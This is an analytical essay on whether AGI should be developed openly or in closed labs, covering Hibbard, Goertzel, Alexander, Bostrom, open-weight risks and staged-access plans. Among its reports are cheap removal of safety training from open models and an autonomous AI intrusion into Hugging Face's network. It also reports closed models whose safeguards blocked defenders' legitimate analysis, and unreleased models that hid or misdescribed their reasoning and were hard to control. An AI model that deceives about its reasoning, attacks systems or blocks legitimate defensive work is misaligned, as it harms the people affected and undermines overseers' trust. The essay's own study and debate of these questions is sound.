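Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a lab's claims. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators working inside the labs would take trade secrets to competitors. It is hard to protect those secrets while allowing independent review, because the technical details needed to judge a model can also be valuable to a rival.

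*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. Either arrangement is better than no inspection, but outsiders still have to trust the company's judgement about what to cut.

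A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the 2025 edition included new questions and new companies. Among developers that release the weights of their main models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

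A lab that restricts publication may also lose researchers who want credit for their discoveries. Nolan cites data from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder thinks the publication rules may have contributed. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google."

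Secrecy was probably not the main reason for leaving, however. Of the people who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which publishes all its research. Nolan's sources also mention higher pay, low morale and the chance to own shares before a company goes public. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, so a closed lab can evidently recruit well if it offers enough money and interesting work.

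Universities also lose researchers to companies. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a study of North American publications from 2000 to 2018. Researchers who left universities for companies in those years accounted for 19% of all AI citations. If the best methods stay secret, universities cannot teach them, and people who want to learn them have to join a company.

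### The case for a narrow bet

Companies also tend to work on a smaller range of ideas. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the diversity of subjects in AI papers had stagnated. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research but more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Work on products can narrow the range further. According to Nolan, DeepMind reassigned most of AlphaFold2's authors, who had built the system for predicting the shapes of proteins, some of them to projects connected with Gemini, Google's commercial language model.

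Training large networks on a lot of data, the approach that seemed too dominant in 2020, went on to produce by far the most capable general systems. If the labs had divided their chips equally among ten approaches, language models would have improved more slowly. Once scaling laws made the return on larger models predictable, concentrating on them was sensible.

A field benefits when people explore many approaches cheaply and then put more money into those that start to work, so the whole field should not necessarily have backed the same approach from the start. Academics kept working on neural networks through the decades when most companies saw little use for them. Closed labs have been very good at putting money into approaches that start to work. Open projects can help with exploration, because they let people continue with an idea after investors lose interest.

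An open project can still be narrow in its methods. OpenCog accepted code from anyone, yet it kept largely the same theory of mind from the private Novamente system to Hyperon. It bet on that theory with much less evidence than the labs had for their own narrow bet in 2020.

### Foundations, companies and institutes

Some organisations combine public code with paid staff and clear decision-making authority. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the foundation has roughly 1,500 member companies, which support a wide range of projects. The foundation employs Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel, so no single chipmaker or cloud company pays him.

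The neural-network library PyTorch began inside Facebook. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also on the governing board. Maintainers continued to make the technical decisions. Rivals can cooperate on PyTorch because they all need it and none of them depends on selling it for revenue. Its developers can also check whether a new version multiplies matrices correctly and whether it does so faster than the old one, which makes the work much easier to divide than research on AGI.

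A similar arrangement might work for the connections between AI systems. Hatta wants a neutral standards body to look after the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, so that no single lab can change it for its own benefit.

| Form | Example | Who pays | Who decides | Main weakness for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-led open project | OpenCog | Grants, clients and donors | The founder and a few developers | Too little money and staff |
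| Foundation | Linux | Companies that use the software | Maintainers | Companies have less reason to pay for something nobody can use yet |
| Company project moved to a foundation | PyTorch | Meta and other large companies | Maintainers on technical matters, a board on money | Companies share the tools but keep their best models |
| Non-profit institute | Ai2 | Donors, public grants and companies | The institute's staff | Much less computing power than the closed labs |

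A non-profit or public institute comes closest to combining a lab's focus with open research. Because Ai2 does not depend on selling access to its models, it can assign full-time staff to one model, publish the data and methods, and report failed experiments. In principle, it could also pay people to spend years testing unfashionable designs, as OpenCog needed. But its $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, one of the largest commitments to fully open models, would cover less than a quarter of the illustrative $650 million cost of one GPT-6 Astra training run.

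## Would AGI built in the open be safer?

A well-funded public institute might be unwise to publish everything it learned about building AGI. A developer can share its safety methods, research, code or finished weights, and these carry very different risks. Sharing safety methods helps almost everyone. Releasing the weights of a very capable model is much riskier, because nobody can take them back. But labs that keep their weights private have had serious accidents too.

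### The case for openness

Supporters of open AGI worried about who would control it as well as what it might do. Hibbard argued in *Open Source AI* (2008) that the people who design and pay for a superhuman AI will be making decisions for all of humanity, whether or not they want to. Anyone who acts for others, such as a politician or a company director, may be tempted to serve themselves instead. The usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing, and Hibbard thought that for AI this required an open-source design.

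Hibbard also expected outsiders to find mistakes. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people however much it improved itself. Hibbard doubted this was possible, because such a proof would have to cover what the AI could achieve in the physical world. Without a guarantee, he thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even a proof might contain errors, which other mathematicians could find only if they could read it.

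Hibbard's last argument, a political one, was that the public and the experts they trust are more likely to cooperate on rules for a design if they can inspect it. As evidence, he cited the users of Vis5D, his open-source program for displaying data in three dimensions, who had been more generous than he expected. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal.

People often compare publishing an AI design to publishing plans for a nuclear weapon. Hibbard rejected the comparison because a nuclear weapon is useful only for destruction, so the elites who control one have good reasons not to use it. By contrast, an elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and more powerful. His argument is a good reason to worry about secret AI, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will use a published design to cause destruction, deliberately or by accident.

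Goertzel and Pitt (2012) were more cautious in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They called their preference for openness intuitive and thought nobody could weigh the arguments rigorously. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also doubted that an elite could keep its AGI safe from others, since its leaders might become corrupt, a member might defect, or outsiders might take the AGI by force.

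They accepted that terrorists could fork an open AGI. They took some comfort in how little use terrorists had made of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because few had the skill to turn it into working technology. But they said nobody could estimate how much protection this gave.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to build AGI before computing became so plentiful that people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force. By 2026 the closed labs had used enormous amounts of computing power to take the lead, and open projects had largely lost the chance to build a carefully taught AGI first.

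In the 2016 post on The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel compared three ways that AGI could lead to disaster. A malicious group could get hold of it, a well-meaning group could make a mistake, or an owner with narrow commercial or military aims could cause harm without intending to. He accepted that openness makes the first more likely, but thought it makes the other two less likely because a varied community with no product to sell would build a more robust and beneficial system.

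Goertzel's argument that an open AGI would be safer depends on open development producing a better AGI, and there is little evidence for that so far. He gave no figures, but hypothetical ones illustrate the problem. Suppose an open AGI has a 4% chance of causing disaster in malicious hands and a 5% chance in everyone else's, for a total of about 9%. If the chances for a closed AGI are 1% and 10%, its total is about 11%, and the open one is safer. But if the closed lab's engineers are as good as the open community, the 10% falls to 5%, the total falls to about 6%, and the closed AGI is safer.

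Goertzel also pointed out that people would react to an AGI. A company's AGI might provoke public anger, and an army's might start an arms race. He said he had no "simple, knockout argument" for openness, but he didn't think his opponents had one for secrecy either.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex begins with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In the 1920s, a group of idealists fears that one country will monopolise the weapon, so they invent a version that anyone can build from car parts and send instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but the device tends to explode if its builder makes a mistake, and someone makes a mistake within a week.

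Alexander then describes a race between two AI developers. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which might come about if the best researchers understand the danger and join the more careful team. Dr. Good loses that head start by publishing the basic principles before the tests are complete.

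The essay's argument depends on AI improving suddenly and being hard to control. Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because many groups would then have similar AIs and the main danger would be one group gaining too much power. In a sudden "hard takeoff", nobody else would have time to respond. In his example, an AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun.

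AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented the proof after using an unreleased research version of Claude. About six years earlier, GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong. Several companies built powerful models in between, so progress has been much closer to the gradual kind that favours openness. But it has sped up recently, and the final steps to AGI could still be sudden.

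In his reply to the essay, Hibbard argued that the first human-level AI would need too much computing power to hide. Governments, perhaps with the help of AI, could find and stop secret projects if the public demanded it. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good really was good, noting that Volkswagen had been able to misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. He most feared an AI that subtly influenced people in conversation on behalf of paying clients. He thought the public could resist that influence more easily if it knew what the AI was for.

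Governments may be able to detect a training run that uses 100,000 chips, but running a finished model takes far less equipment. Meta's Muse Spark Open fits on two powerful desktop computers. Once a developer releases the weights, no government can watch everyone who uses them.

### The "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute also worried, more generally, that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe, whether OpenCog or a closed lab, would very probably wipe out humanity. On this view, even publishing theories of how to build AGI is a mistake. Goertzel replied in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He could not find a clear statement of the Institute's argument, so he put one together from four premises and answered each.

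| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people | Plausible, but far from certain |
| Human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly similar values could soon lose all respect for them | Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust |
| An AGI above a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has clearly matched a highly intelligent person, and the path to that point will be gradual |
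| Unless the AGI started from a provably safe design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist | Nobody knows how likely this is, and experiments with early AGIs will help to find out |

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Such a proof would depend on an understanding of physics that might change, and on a precise definition of "friendliness" that nobody had. He proposed building simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an AI to guard against other AIs.

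This is a reasonable defence of building AGI, but a weaker defence of building it in public. Goertzel wrote in the same post that he worried much less about a hard takeoff than about malicious people using early AGIs to cause destruction on a huge scale. Publishing the code of early AGIs makes that danger worse.

### How sharing could make it harder to stop

Nick Bostrom's paper on openness divides the long-term danger into two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people in charge of it use it for the common good. Bostrom argues that openness could make the control problem worse by producing a closer race:

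1. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.
2. Some safety work may be possible only when the rest of the AI is finished. Bostrom imagines that it takes six months.
3. A leader that is a year ahead can stop for those six months and still be first, but one that is two months ahead would lose its place.
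4. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will carry on without the safety work.

If each competitor had an independent 10% chance of carrying on regardless, the chance that at least one did so would be 41% with five competitors and 88% with twenty. Competition also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable, because a developer in a close race could fall behind by adopting them.

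Openness also makes it less likely that one developer will take all the benefits and decide the future alone. It shifts influence to the governments and companies that can already afford computing power if that is what is scarce, or to small groups if all that is missing is an idea.

Bostrom illustrates the second case with a model in which every researcher has the same chance of finding each missing idea. Suppose one person has a 9.5% chance of finding a particular idea within a few years, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If each has to find three ideas without access to others' work, the team is almost 300 times as likely to succeed (0.63³ ÷ 0.095³). If other people have already published two of the ideas, the team is only about seven times as likely. Open publication would therefore help a small group like OpenCog compete with larger teams, but it would help a small and careless group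 just as much.

OpenAI's founders hoped that if many people had powerful AIs, the good ones would keep the bad ones in check. Bostrom doubted this. Systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw, and some technologies may be much easier to attack with than to defend against. In that case, every additional owner of a powerful AI adds to the danger.

Bostrom thought openness could help with the control problem in one way. Developers find out quickly if their AI is less capable than they believed, but they can be wrong about its safety for a long time, so outsiders with no stake in the project are especially useful for checking safety. For this reason, he treated each kind of openness separately.

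| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main risk | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Every developer can use them and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal how the AI works | Clearly good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Research and source code | Faster progress and more outside scrutiny | A closer race when advanced AI is near | Probably good early on, but risky later |
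| Goals and governance | More trust between rivals | Little | Generally good |

A developer might publish its research at first and stop later, as OpenAI did. Bostrom saw a problem with this plan because people want openness partly as a promise that everyone will share the benefits of AGI, and a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't really made that promise.

### Open weights in practice

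The close race that Bostrom feared has arrived, even though the leading labs are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, so secrecy has not given either a comfortable lead. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed model, half the time that Bostrom imagined for the final safety work. Pausing is harder in a close race but still possible. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

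*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five things that set open-weight models apart: more people can use them, adapt them and run them on their own computers, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. The first three attract both honest users and criminals, and the last two mean that a developer can't correct a mistake.

The comparison with Linux fails here. Linux users install security fixes to protect themselves, but an AI model's safeguards protect other people from the user. A user who wants to do harm therefore has no reason to install a version with better safeguards, and can keep the old one forever.

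Users can also remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Another team did the same to a closed model through a service that let customers train it further, but a company can shut down such a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive.

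Many people remove the safeguards from open models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. The count doesn't measure how often these models are used for crime, and some people want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction.

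There is much less evidence of serious harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns that this does not prove they are safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger from the largest models, because these are hard to run and adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. It adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

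In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought that a lack of skill stopped terrorists from using public knowledge. That is less comforting now, because AI can supply some of that skill. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that the leading developers and the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible possibility.

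A developer can try to measure a model's danger before releasing it. In August 2025, OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in the risky fields of biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" level of risk in biology. The test is sensible because it assumes that somebody will remove the safeguards. But better training methods may later make the model more dangerous, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

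### Accidents behind closed doors

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. It carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and obtained passwords and some internal data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of its models, including one it had not yet released. Keeping a model's weights private did not prevent it from harming people outside the company that built it.

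Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, including Anthropic's, but the safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company during the analysis. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, but advised other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

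A closed lab might have solved part of this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model in advance. Still, the incident is good evidence that open-weight models can improve security as well as threaten it.

Safety researchers need published weights too. By experimenting on downloaded models such as Llama 2, outsiders found out how easily safety training can be undone. A closed lab's customers see only the model's answers. This supports Hibbard's view that many people should look for errors, although published weights are far harder to read than the kind of design he had in mind. Nobody can find a hidden goal by reading billions of numbers, whereas OpenCog's rules are at least in a form that a programmer can follow.

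Some employees of the closed labs now doubt that secrecy will be enough to keep AGI safe. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the strongest unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that many staff no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees disagreed about whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

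The public can't check these anonymous accounts, which is a drawback of secrecy. If they are right, publishing the weights of these models would be reckless. But an Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports that.

### Between open and closed

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rejects a single rule for all models. Releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, withholding the weights of others might hold back science or concentrate power, and some models might be dangerous either way. A 2024 American government review, summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, reached a similar position. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act as models improved.

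In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines an AGI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to run the system. This approach would suit a design with an explicit list of goals better than a language model, whose behaviour depends on weights that nobody fully understands.

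Developers could also give different people different levels of access. Researchers and defenders could use a stronger or less restricted model than the public, and the developer could withdraw access from anyone who misused it. Some of the people Mills interviewed would go further and keep the strongest models inside the labs, which would sell products based on them. Staged access is reversible, unlike a release of weights, but the company still chooses who gets access. Outside auditors could check on the company, provided that it can't control what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly tried to control what auditors publish.

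The AI 2040 plan, a set of proposals for managing the arrival of superhuman AI, would reduce the company's control much more. The United States and China would agree to limit the pace of AI development and monitor each other's data centres. In the planners' preferred version, the leading projects would immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They would keep the weights in guarded data centres, where anyone could pay to run experiments on the newest models.

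Under the plan, a developer would publish its training method but keep the weights private, so outsiders could examine how it trained a model but could not copy the model and remove its safeguards. Open-weight companies such as Moonshot now do almost the reverse.

The planners compared this version with two more secretive ones and made what they call very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each.

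| Version | Who sees the research | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for others | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | 14% |

They prefer the leakiest version because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. If only a few officials and company employees understand the newest systems, the officials have to rely on the companies they are supposed to regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes, and it would be harder for a company or government to train a model with secret loyalties.

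Protecting the weights would still be difficult. The plan would limit all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy a 1.4-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3, in about 16 days. The limit would therefore work only if people also checked what was leaving, and the plan includes a public record for that purpose.

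The planners expect shared algorithms to slow the race, because a company has less reason to hurry towards a discovery that its rivals will see at once. Bostrom expected sharing to make the race closer. Both could be right. If the two governments can agree on a speed limit and enforce it, a close race matters less, since nobody gains by skipping safety work. Without that agreement, the plan would give every developer the leader's methods and leave each free to try to use them first.

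The plan's supporters admit that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it. They also worry that companies would avoid tests that might embarrass them, because they could no longer hide the results.
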